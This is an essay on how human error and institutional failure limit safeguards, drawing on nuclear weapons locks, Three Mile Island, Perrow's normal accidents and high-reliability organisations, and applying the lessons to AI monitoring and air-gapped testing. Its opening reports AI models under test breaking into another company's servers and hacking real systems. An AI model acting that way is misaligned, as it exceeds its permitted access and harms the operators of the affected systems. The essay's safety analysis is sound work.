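# Human and institutional error as a limit on technical safeguards for AI

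## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

Human error and institutional failure limit what safeguards can do in artificial intelligence (AI), as they do in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, but people who study these fields disagree about how much. A safeguard is anything that prevents, detects or limits a failure. It may be technical, like a lock or a program that monitors another program, or procedural, like a checklist or a rule that two people must sign. Some writers argue that no technical safeguard can remove the risks of AI, because those risks depend ultimately on human judgement and on the organisations that build and run the systems. Others reply that engineers and regulators have already cut human error sharply in fields such as aviation and medicine, and can do the same for AI. The dispute became urgent in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning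 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), AI models under test at OpenAI broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, weeks after the first warning signs, and Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

### The technical fix

The hope that engineering can get round human weakness is much older than AI. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the phrase "technological fix" to 1965 and to Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear research. A technological fix, or "technical fix" for short, is a device or piece of engineering meant to solve a problem without changing how people or institutions behave.

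Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, distinguished social problems from technological ones by how many people have to change their minds. A social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, and the traditional remedy is to persuade or force each of them to change. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg observed that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was fairly simple. He therefore asked how many social problems engineers could turn into technological ones.

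Road deaths were one of his examples. A campaign for careful driving has to work on every driver, on every trip, and some people will drive drunk regardless. A car that protects its occupants in a severe crash saves some of those drivers anyway. The fix limits the harm from drunk driving without changing how people behave.

Weinberg was franker about the weaknesses of his idea than his reputation suggests. He wrote that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", holding only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made large-scale war less likely without making anyone more peaceable, and he considered the resulting peace very fragile. He agreed with his critics that putting a fix into effect requires social action, but he thought technology could give reformers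 more time and more options.

That leaves the practical matter of telling a promising fix from a hopeless one. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed three rules for this in *Nature* in December 2008, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains through their contrast between vaccinating children and teaching them to read:

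- The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine does, which is why vaccination succeeds in the United States despite a health system that Sarewitz and Nelson considered notoriously dysfunctional.
- People must be able to judge the effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effectiveness is hard to argue with. No method of teaching reading has won that kind of agreement.
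- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccine researchers have had one for two centuries.

Sarewitz and Nelson expected progress to be much harder where knowledge can only take effect through training, incentives and organisational structure. Sarewitz added that research on such problems deserves support as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, and that nobody should advertise it as a solution. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the rules as a broad heuristic and recast them as a formal procedure for screening technologies.

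Even so, the requirement about cause and effect sorts AI safeguards fairly well. A test computer with no network connection of any kind contains nearly all of the relevant mechanism, since a program on it has no network over which to send data. A monitoring program contains much less of it, because someone has to choose what triggers an alert, and someone with the authority to stop the work has to read it.

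### Active errors, latent conditions and layered defences

The standard vocabulary for where error enters a system comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separated two ways in which people contribute to disasters. An active error is a mistake by someone at the point of action, such as a pilot or a control-room operator, and its effect is immediate. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or regulators leave in the system, where it may lie harmless for years until something else goes wrong. (In 1990 Reason called both of them "failures".)

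The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* was lost off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. Leaving them open was the active error. The latent conditions already existed. The crew was too small and overworked, and managers were pressing hard for ships to keep a tight schedule at Dover. According to Reason, the official inquiry concluded that the people on the spot had mostly inherited defects from poor design, conflicting goals and bad management decisions.

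Reason took his figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, whose analysts had reviewed 180 reports of significant events received in 1983 and 1984. They identified 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing. Reason added these together and concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made, while operators had initiated only about 8%. The 92% is less striking than it looks, because people design and manufacture every machine, so almost any cause except an outside event counts as man-made. The 8% is more informative, although it depends on how the analysts sorted their cases. The largest item under human performance, at 43%, was deficient procedures or documentation, which the operators who follow them have usually not written.

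Reason was hopeful about prevention. Nobody can foresee every local trigger of an accident, but an inspector with access to the system and knowledge of it can look for latent conditions before anything happens. He also acknowledged that if investigators could recognise latent conditions only after a particular accident, the theory would be discredited, as the search for accident-prone personalities had been.

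Reason's best-known image comes from *Human error* (2000), which compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered (alarms, barriers, automatic shutdowns), some are people, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice seldom matters because the next slice stops the hazard, but harm follows when holes in many slices briefly line up. Active errors and latent conditions create the holes. Managers therefore need to reduce dangerous errors and, since they will never wholly succeed, build systems that can withstand the rest.

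Latent conditions can result from institutional failure. An institutional failure is a harmful outcome that an organisation's incentives, information flow or authority produce, even if no individual breaks a rule. Reason's 1990 paper describes the usual mechanism. Every organisation divides limited money, people and time between production and safety. Resources put into production bring a fairly certain return and quick, clear feedback. The return on safety is uncertain, and success means only that no accident happens, so organisations tend to favour production in the short run.

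It is also hard to get bad news to the top of an organisation. Managers may blame a poor safety record on careless operators and reassure themselves by listing the safety devices they have already installed. A technical safeguard can therefore stop people from investigating a warning. Reason borrowed a scale of how organisations respond to such warnings from the safety expert Ron Westrum. The worst organisations deny the warnings, sometimes by punishing the person who raised them. Others repair the one faulty part or discipline the one operator, but deny that the problem is wider. The best reform the whole system.

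### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI risk "comes down to human error" can mean any of three things, and evidence that settles one may not settle the other two.

The mildest version of the claim is that people can reduce error but never eliminate it. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, held that human fallibility can be moderated but not eliminated. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), who apply the study of industrial disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, similarly hold that specific measures help to mitigate risk but never solve it completely. Evidence against the claim would have to be a design that makes a whole class of error impossible without introducing another. A clean record would not be enough, because after n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level.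 For example, 1,000 clean trials rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. The claim is very hard to refute because it is consistent with any error rate above zero. For the same reason, it settles little about whether a system is safe enough to use, since airlines and hospitals operate with some error every day.

A stronger claim is that a technical fix moves error from the operator to the people who design, maintain and manage the system. Reason argued in 1990 that elaborate defences had largely protected many hazardous technologies from single failures but had also made them opaque to the people who controlled them, and that more "engineering fixes" could not solve the remaining problems. The nuclear figures fit this account, but they give the share of causes that lay with operators only for the early 1980s. They cannot show that error moved, because they do not include the share before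 the automatic defences were installed.

A lasting fall in accidents per flight or per operation after a fix would refute the claim that the amount of error stays the same and only changes place. A more careful version of the claim allows the total to fall while some new errors appear further up the organisation. Refuting that version would require showing that faults in design, maintenance and management did no more harm after the fix than before it. Moving error upwards is not always bad, because a designer has time to think and colleagues who can check the work, which a pilot in an emergency may lack. But a designer's mistake goes into every copy of the product.

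The third claim is that the remaining error is too large for a technology whose worst failure nobody can undo. Weinberg came close to making this claim about nuclear energy, which he called a Faustian bargain. He explained in *Nuclear energy*, written after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, that the technology demands unprecedented expertise, attention to detail and social stability. He did not conclude that society should give it up. He wanted both engineering and institutional changes: reactors to be more isolated, further technical improvements, a professional corps to run them and heightened security.

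This claim requires that the worst failure is possible and irreversible, that ordinary error can trigger it, and that the chance of this happening over the technology's whole life is higher than society ought to accept. Evidence that the worst outcome cannot happen, that people could interrupt a failure midway, or that the chance of disaster stays tiny over all uses combined would count against the claim. How small that chance must be is a value judgement that cannot be settled by accident statistics.

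Successes in other fields also carry over less easily to this claim than to the other two. Kroll and colleagues recall a saying from aviation that checklists "are written in blood", meaning that people often adopted them only after a disaster. A field cannot learn this way if the disaster leaves no chance to try again. It would have to learn from near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and that requires people to report them and managers to listen.

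Many people accept one of the argument's claims but reject another. Kroll and colleagues, for example, insist that nobody can fully solve the risks of complex systems, but they reject talk of "existential risk" from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from the real systems where harm arises.

### The arithmetic of repeated trials

The third claim often leans on a short calculation. Let p be the chance that a single trial fails and n the number of trials. One trial goes well with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not alter the odds of another, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

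1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that engineers set up a test environment wrongly once in every 1,000 attempts, and that their company runs 1,000 tests. The chance of at least one faulty set-up is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A safeguard that cuts the error rate to 1 in 10,000 lowers this chance to about 9.5%. If the company then runs ten times as many tests, the chance returns to about 63%.

If p stays fixed at any value above zero, the probability of disaster approaches certainty as n grows, which is why disaster can seem bound to come "sooner or later". But p can fall over time. If the chance of a disaster were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance over all future years would stay just under 2%. Error that never reaches zero therefore does not by itself make catastrophe inevitable, because the outcome depends on whether safeguards improve faster than use expands.

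The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and often they are not. Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese picture for treating failure as random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of the metaphor, does describe the holes as opening and closing at random. The criticism applies less to Reason than to his diagram, since he wrote in the same article that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. If engineers copy one faulty template into 1,000 test environments, they get 1,000 failures together. For the same average p, such clustering makes a run with no failures likelier than the formula implies, but makes a bad run far worse. By contrast, when one cause can defeat several safeguards in a row, multiplying their separate failure rates makes the whole arrangement look safer than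 it is.

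## Locks, interlocks and the calculation of operator error, 1950s to 1979

The United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Western Europe in 1954, and at first it relied mostly on guards, American custodial officers and rules to prevent misuse. By the early 1960s, officials in Washington worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might fire one. President Kennedy halted further deliveries to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

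### Coded locks and the two-person rule

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, defines the lock, called a permissive action link, as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. The 1962 version for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles was an electro-mechanical switch. Where the switch would not fit, a combination lock covered the socket for the plug that armed the bomb.

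Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four things that such a lock might do, in order of technical difficulty:

1. stop a single psychotic individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or a battle;
4. keep a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

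Wiesner thought existing precautions dealt at least partly with the lone psychotic. He did not think any lock could fully protect a seized weapon until engineers built a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) still described such measures as ways to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

Wiesner also noted that commanders could keep the code at any level they liked, and could even give it to the American custodial officer in the field. The weapon would then have the same readiness, and be under the same control, as it was without a lock. The protection a permissive action link provides therefore depends on an administrative decision about who holds the code.

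The two-person rule, a procedural safeguard, requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised action. The rule stops a lone saboteur and catches many slips. It does much less against two people who agree to break it or who misunderstand the task in the same way. Neither the rule nor a code protects against a bad order from the top, since the President has sole authority over the use of the weapons and a correct code proves only that the order is authentic.

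Preventing accidental detonation required a different kind of protection. An interlock is a device that blocks one step until some other condition holds. Modern American warheads contain two, called stronglinks, which keep electrical energy away from the parts that detonate the weapon. One lets energy through only after a person enters a signal, and the other only after it receives a signal that matches the weapon's expected flight. The warhead also has a weaklink near the stronglinks, a part that is needed for detonation and is deliberately fragile. In a fire or a crash, the weaklink fails before the stronglinks do, so the weapon can't detonate.

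Designers have to show that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation is at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million per accident. For 10,000 weapons, the lifetime figure would imply a total chance of about 1 in 100,000. But both limits cover only the period before the weapon receives its enabling signals, so they leave out the chance that somebody sends those signals by mistake or without authority. That chance depends on codes and the two-person rule.

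### The dispute over the eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the US Air Force had set the unlocking code for its silo-based Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about delays to an authorised launch than about an unauthorised one. When a congressional committee asked whether this was true, the Pentagon replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

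Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own technical manuals. The manual in force in 1973 shows the enabling panel with all eight switches at zero and gives zeros as the normal setting. The launch checklist had the crew turn one switch and included no step for entering a different code. A step for inserting an unlock code first appears in the manual of March 1978, after the Air Force had replaced the panels. The denial, as Blair quotes it, does not explain the missing step, and his account is much better documented.

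Blair also quotes a declassified official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force. It describes the 1977 change as "removing the launch enable code from the LCC", the launch control centre. So before 1977 the crews had the code in front of them, and the lock could not restrain them, whatever the digits were.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied these devices, thinks that Blair conflated two kinds of lock. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) explained that a permissive action link sits inside the weapon, whereas the Minuteman code controlled the launching equipment. He wrote that permissive action links were meant for weapons that an enemy or an ally might capture, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. That purpose fits the main political worry of 1962, though Wiesner's list also included unauthorised use by American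 troops. In a later post, *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) wrote that the codes on missiles at home were meant to restrain launch officers. The older safeguard was two keys set too far apart for one person to turn at once, and from what he had read, the officers had all found a way round it.

According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command made the 1977 change because it wanted to save money by cutting crews, rather than to replace fallible people with a safeguard. The remaining officers would have to go on duty more often, so it decided to let one sleep while the other stayed awake. (Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it.) With one officer asleep, the rule no longer protected the missiles, so a code from outside had to replace it. The new panels were a real improvement, but for years before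 that, the coded lock and the two-person rule had both existed on paper without giving full protection.

An officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* says today's Minuteman has no single point of failure. That helps, but one cause can still disable several safeguards together. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they ran into it again when they tried to calculate reactor safety.

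### Putting a number on a mistake

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from the separate failures that could lead to one. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published it. His team drew event trees, which start with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome. The team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

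Some branches depend on a person opening a valve or reading a dial, so the team needed error rates for people as well as for pumps. It used the work of Alan Swain at Sandia, the weapons laboratory that had also developed the coded locks. Swain had published his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1963, and after WASH-1400 he and his colleague Henry Guttmann expanded it into a manual for the whole industry. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into steps, looks for places where the equipment or instructions make mistakes likely, and gives each step an error probability. The analyst then estimates how often someone would catch the error in time and what would happen if nobody did, suggests changes, and recalculates.

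Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, work through an example from WASH-1400. A technician has to check the calibration of three instruments, and first he sets up his test equipment. If he sets it up wrongly, all three instruments will seem to need adjusting, and he will put all three out of line. The analysts estimated the chances like this:

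- He sets up the equipment wrongly: 0.01.
- He adjusts the first instrument and suspects nothing: 1.
- He finds that the second instrument also needs adjusting and still suspects nothing: 0.1.
- Having accepted two adjustments, he accepts the third: 1.

The product is 0.001. If the technician's mistakes on the three instruments were independent, each with a chance of 0.01, the chance of getting all three wrong would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The shared set-up makes the triple failure a thousand times more likely.

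Swain and Guttmann then refined the example. They assumed that half of the faulty set-ups would cause large errors, which a competent technician would probably notice, and their estimate fell to about 0.0005. It fell only because they had described the job in more detail. They acknowledged that the 0.1 for the technician's lack of suspicion came from judgement.

### Why a second checker helps less than expected

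The same reasoning applies when one person checks another. Suppose that two inspectors each miss a certain fault with probability p = 0.01. If they are independent, both miss it with probability 0.0001. Swain and Guttmann considered full independence between people unusual, so they defined five levels of dependence. Each level gives the chance that the second inspector misses the fault when the first already has:

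| Dependence | Second misses, given that the first did | With p = 0.01 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The formulas for the intermediate levels move the second inspector's error rate part of the way from p towards certainty. The handbook gives the distance as 5% for the low level, 15% for the moderate level and 50% for the high level. Its worked examples match the low and high formulas exactly. The moderate formula moves the rate one-seventh of the way, or a little over 14%, which the handbook rounds to 15%.

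A second inspector cuts the number of missed faults by a factor of 100 if the two inspectors are independent, but only by a factor of 2 under high dependence. A manager who requires two signatures and wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate the added protection by a factor of 50.

Swain and Guttmann used the example of an income tax form to explain dependence. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again the same way will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up is a better check, and starting over a day later makes the second sum nearly independent of the first. But waiting does not help with an ambiguous instruction, because the person is likely to misread it the same way the next day. Dependence between two people also increases the more alike they are in training, status and responsibility. Two missile officers on the same shift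 are alike in most of these ways, so the two-person rule probably gives less protection than two independent checks would.

The levels of dependence are based on little evidence. Swain and Guttmann tried a logarithmic scale and dropped it because the results looked unrealistically low. They also dropped a scale that divided the range into quarters, because even low dependence then made joint errors far more common than independence did. They settled on values that gave "believable answers", called them interim, and asked analysts to use real data where it existed. Yang and Park, who study human reliability in South Korea, point out that the values never had a documented technical basis, but that analysts have kept applying them unchanged.

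WASH-1400 had a similar weakness on a larger scale. In 1978 an NRC review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's method but found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania.

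1. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, so the generators no longer carried enough heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but two closed valves blocked their water for eight minutes.
2. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let it out, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down. That ended the chain reaction, but nuclear fuel goes on giving off heat and still needs cooling.
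3. The relief valve should have closed again a few seconds later. It stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it.
4. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.
5. Emergency pumps automatically began to inject water. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the system. That level was rising, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. Their training had warned them never to let the pressuriser fill up. Within five minutes of the start they had switched off one emergency pump and turned the flow from the other right down.
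6. More than an hour later the main coolant pumps were shaking from the steam in the water, and the operators switched those off too. The water sank below the top of the fuel, which overheated.
7. At 6:22 a.m., soon after a supervisor from the next shift had arrived, the crew closed a second valve and stopped the leak. Years later engineers found that about half the core had melted.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which had twelve members and was chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission concluded that the main cause was "people-related problems and not equipment problems", according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. It meant not only the operators but also the company that ran the plant, its suppliers and the NRC. It found the NRC "so preoccupied with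 the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. Once the NRC had labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, it could finish licensing a single plant without solving the problem.

There had been warnings before Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, wrote that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident. He asked his company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the NRC had also known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. According to MIT Technology Review, Kemeny later described a manufacturer's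 head of operator training who was proud of having banned engineers from teaching because nobody could understand them. Institutional failure therefore contributed a good deal to the operators' active errors, and the sociologist Charles Perrow went further and traced the accident to the design of such plants.

The operators' error was the hardest part of the Three Mile Island accident to capture in the calculations. THERP works best when somebody skips a step or turns the wrong switch while following a known procedure. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the situation and turned the right switches for the one they thought they were in. An analyst could have included that mistake only by imagining it first. The misunderstanding was also a common cause. It led the crew to override the automatic injection of water, and it weakened every human check in the control room, because everyone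 there was reading the same misleading panel.

The accident also gave some reason to suspect that the headline figure was too low, though one event cannot establish a rate. American commercial reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melted core in that time was about 2%.

Defenders of the method could reply that WASH-1400 had rightly ranked small leaks and operator mistakes as bigger dangers than the giant pipe break on which regulators had concentrated. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their figures were good enough to compare one arrangement of equipment and procedures with another, and to make rough comparisons between plants. Such comparisons can hold even if every absolute number is too low, as long as the error affects both sides about equally. The final edition, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook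 of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, also gives finding error-prone designs and procedures as a separate purpose. Such a search should find, for example, a panel light that shows the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's actual position. This defence is sound, but it supports using the method to improve a plant much more strongly than it supports using the method's total to prove that the plant is safe enough.

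Defenders could also point to the containment building, the thick concrete shell around the reactor. On the afternoon of the accident, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside it, and the shell withstood the jump in pressure without anyone in the control room having to understand what was happening. According to the GAO review, several studies concluded that the radiation had a negligible effect on people's physical health, although the accident demoralised them. Some radioactive gas still escaped from the building next door, where pumps in the containment basement had automatically sent leaked water early on the morning of the accident.

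## Can organisations run dangerous technology safely? The dispute of 1979 to 2014

The Three Mile Island commission mostly blamed people and organisations for the accident, which suggested that better ones could run a reactor safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who traced the accident to the plant's design, doubted this. He found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, so he proposed one in *Normal accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling.

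### Perrow's theory

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways its operators cannot foresee or observe. For example, a chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, but a fault in the first stage can then cause unexpected trouble in the second. An assembly line is much simpler, because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

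In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that people have little time to intervene. Such systems also tend to have a fixed order of steps, little slack, and no backups except those the designers thought to include. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. If a university lecturer falls ill, for example, the department can find a substitute or move the class.

Perrow placed technologies and organisations on a chart with these two dimensions. Some of his examples are:

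| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Perrow worried about the systems in the top right corner, which are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets two or three small failures combine in a way that baffles the operators, and tight coupling lets the damage spread before they work out what is happening. He called the result a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because it arises from the system's own character, though he accepted that it might be very rare. He distinguished it from the far more common component failure accident, such as a burst dam, in which a part breaks and the damage follows a path that people understand. He thought people could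 prevent component failure accidents.

After an accident, engineers usually add an alarm, a backup or an automatic shutdown. Perrow objected that such precautions make the system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. Adding a safeguard to a system with n parts creates n new pairs of parts that could interact. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators were testing a new safety arrangement when they lost control of the reactor. The objection is weaker against a simple barrier such as a concrete containment building, which interacts with very little else.

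Perrow also thought that these systems need both central and local control, which conflict. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move quickly and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But the systems are also complex, and only the people on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He doubted that one organisation could provide both kinds of control.

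Perrow's advice depended on how much harm a technology could do and how hard it would be to give up. In 1984 he recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting genetic research and some marine transport, and keeping chemical plants and aircraft with modest improvements. *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, added that a system could be made less dangerous without closing it by shrinking it, moving it away from cities, or separating parts that don't need to be together. He noted that there was no engineering reason to put pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors. Such changes can reduce efficiency. Canada's reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient.

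### The carriers and the control rooms

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead for organisations that ran hazardous operations and rarely failed. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, named three: a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

The carriers should have been the hardest to run safely. Jets land at short intervals on a moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about twenty years old, half the officers leave every year, and nearly the whole crew is replaced in about forty months. The researchers followed two carriers under four captains to find out why so little went wrong.

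They gave much of the credit to redundancy, having a second way to do a task or catch a mistake. A jet landing on a carrier hooks a cable, and the crew must already have set the stopping machinery for that aircraft's weight and speed. A setting for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the hook, and a setting for too light a one may let the jet roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in separate compartments set the machinery's four engines by hand, so only a mistake in the control tower could make all four wrong together. As the crew repeat the settings, up to a dozen people listen and react at once to anything unusual.

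In April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* completed her 250,000th landing, by which time crews had set her landing equipment about a million times. The Navy had no record of losing any of her aircraft to a wrong setting. By the 3/n rule, a million independent successes rule out only failure rates above about 3 in a million. Experienced deck crews recalled six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet over twenty years, and the researchers estimated the rate at about one in a million.

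On a carrier's flight deck, anyone who sees something wrong, even the most junior sailor, must stop flying operations without asking a superior first. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being mistaken. The Navy is still a strict hierarchy, so the carriers seemed to have found a way round Perrow's dilemma by keeping central command while letting people on the spot override it.

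Training never stops either. Almost everyone aboard is learning one job and teaching another, and newcomers keep questioning old habits. Rochlin and colleagues thought this constant turnover helped to prevent complacency. Training takes time and money, though. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to the crew and equipment visibly rose.

Air traffic controllers had similar habits. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how colleagues gathered round a controller whose screen was filling up, watched for conflicts and suggested solutions, while supervisors held back from giving orders. Controllers also kept aircraft at least five miles apart, a distance chosen to err on the side of safety.

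Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned these observations into a theory of how people in such organisations think. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* explains that their 1999 paper with David Obstfeld treated reliability as something people have to achieve again every day, through "collective mindfulness". They identified five habits: worrying about small failures, distrusting simple explanations, watching operations closely, preparing to recover from surprises, and deferring to expertise over rank. One of their examples was a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

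It is less certain how far the findings extend beyond these crews. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the same research, acknowledges that the researchers studied particular units, which did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. A crew's reliability culture can also fail quickly. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. APSF (2003), an American anaesthesia safety foundation, reported that crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain had not done so, and that the culture aboard had collapsed "in a matter of hours".

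The international federation of air traffic controllers still uses the theory's five habits to describe its members' work (IFATCA, 2025), though *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* found a gap between theory and practice in air traffic control. The carriers' crews also got constant feedback on small mistakes, because they landed thousands of aircraft on each deployment. Many dangerous technologies lack this advantage. For example, crews that guard against nuclear war get very little feedback.

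### Sagan tests both theories on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they should have been a favourable case for high-reliability theory. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and it had never caused an accidental nuclear detonation or war. Sagan worked out what each theory predicted, then searched the archives for near misses.

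One of his cases concerned a radar station at Thule, Greenland, which watched for Soviet missiles. If its signal stopped, commanders in the United States could not tell whether an attack had destroyed the station or a cable had broken. During the 1960s the Air Force therefore kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling nearby so that its crew could check whether the station was still there. On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent on the bomber caught fire. The crew bailed out, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium but did not set off a nuclear explosion.

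Sagan pointed out that the bomber, which was there to prevent a false alarm, could have caused one. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had detonated fully, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they would in an attack. He found no evidence that the planners had considered this. The engineers also deserve some credit, since the bombs' design kept the ordinary explosives from setting off a nuclear blast.

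His best-known case is the false alarm of 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Engineers had planned to test new software by simulating a world war on an offline backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. Instead, the simulated attack fed into the live system for three minutes. Warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, the National Security Archive reports. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The satellites and radars showed no launches. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack.

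Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 happened because someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that was simulating an attack had "inexplicably" reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The newspaper account blamed one person's carelessness for a failure in a poorly understood system. GAO, Congress's audit office, had warned the Air Force of serious problems with the system, but the Air Force accepted it anyway in September 1979.

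Events over the next few months support both theories. On 5 March 1980, during a test, a computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, in another test, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data again went out as real. A general was supervising on both days. The memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) differ on whether the operator made the mistake or followed a wrong order. But for the second test NORAD had warned everyone involved 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, so people recognised the error at once. No forces reacted on either day.

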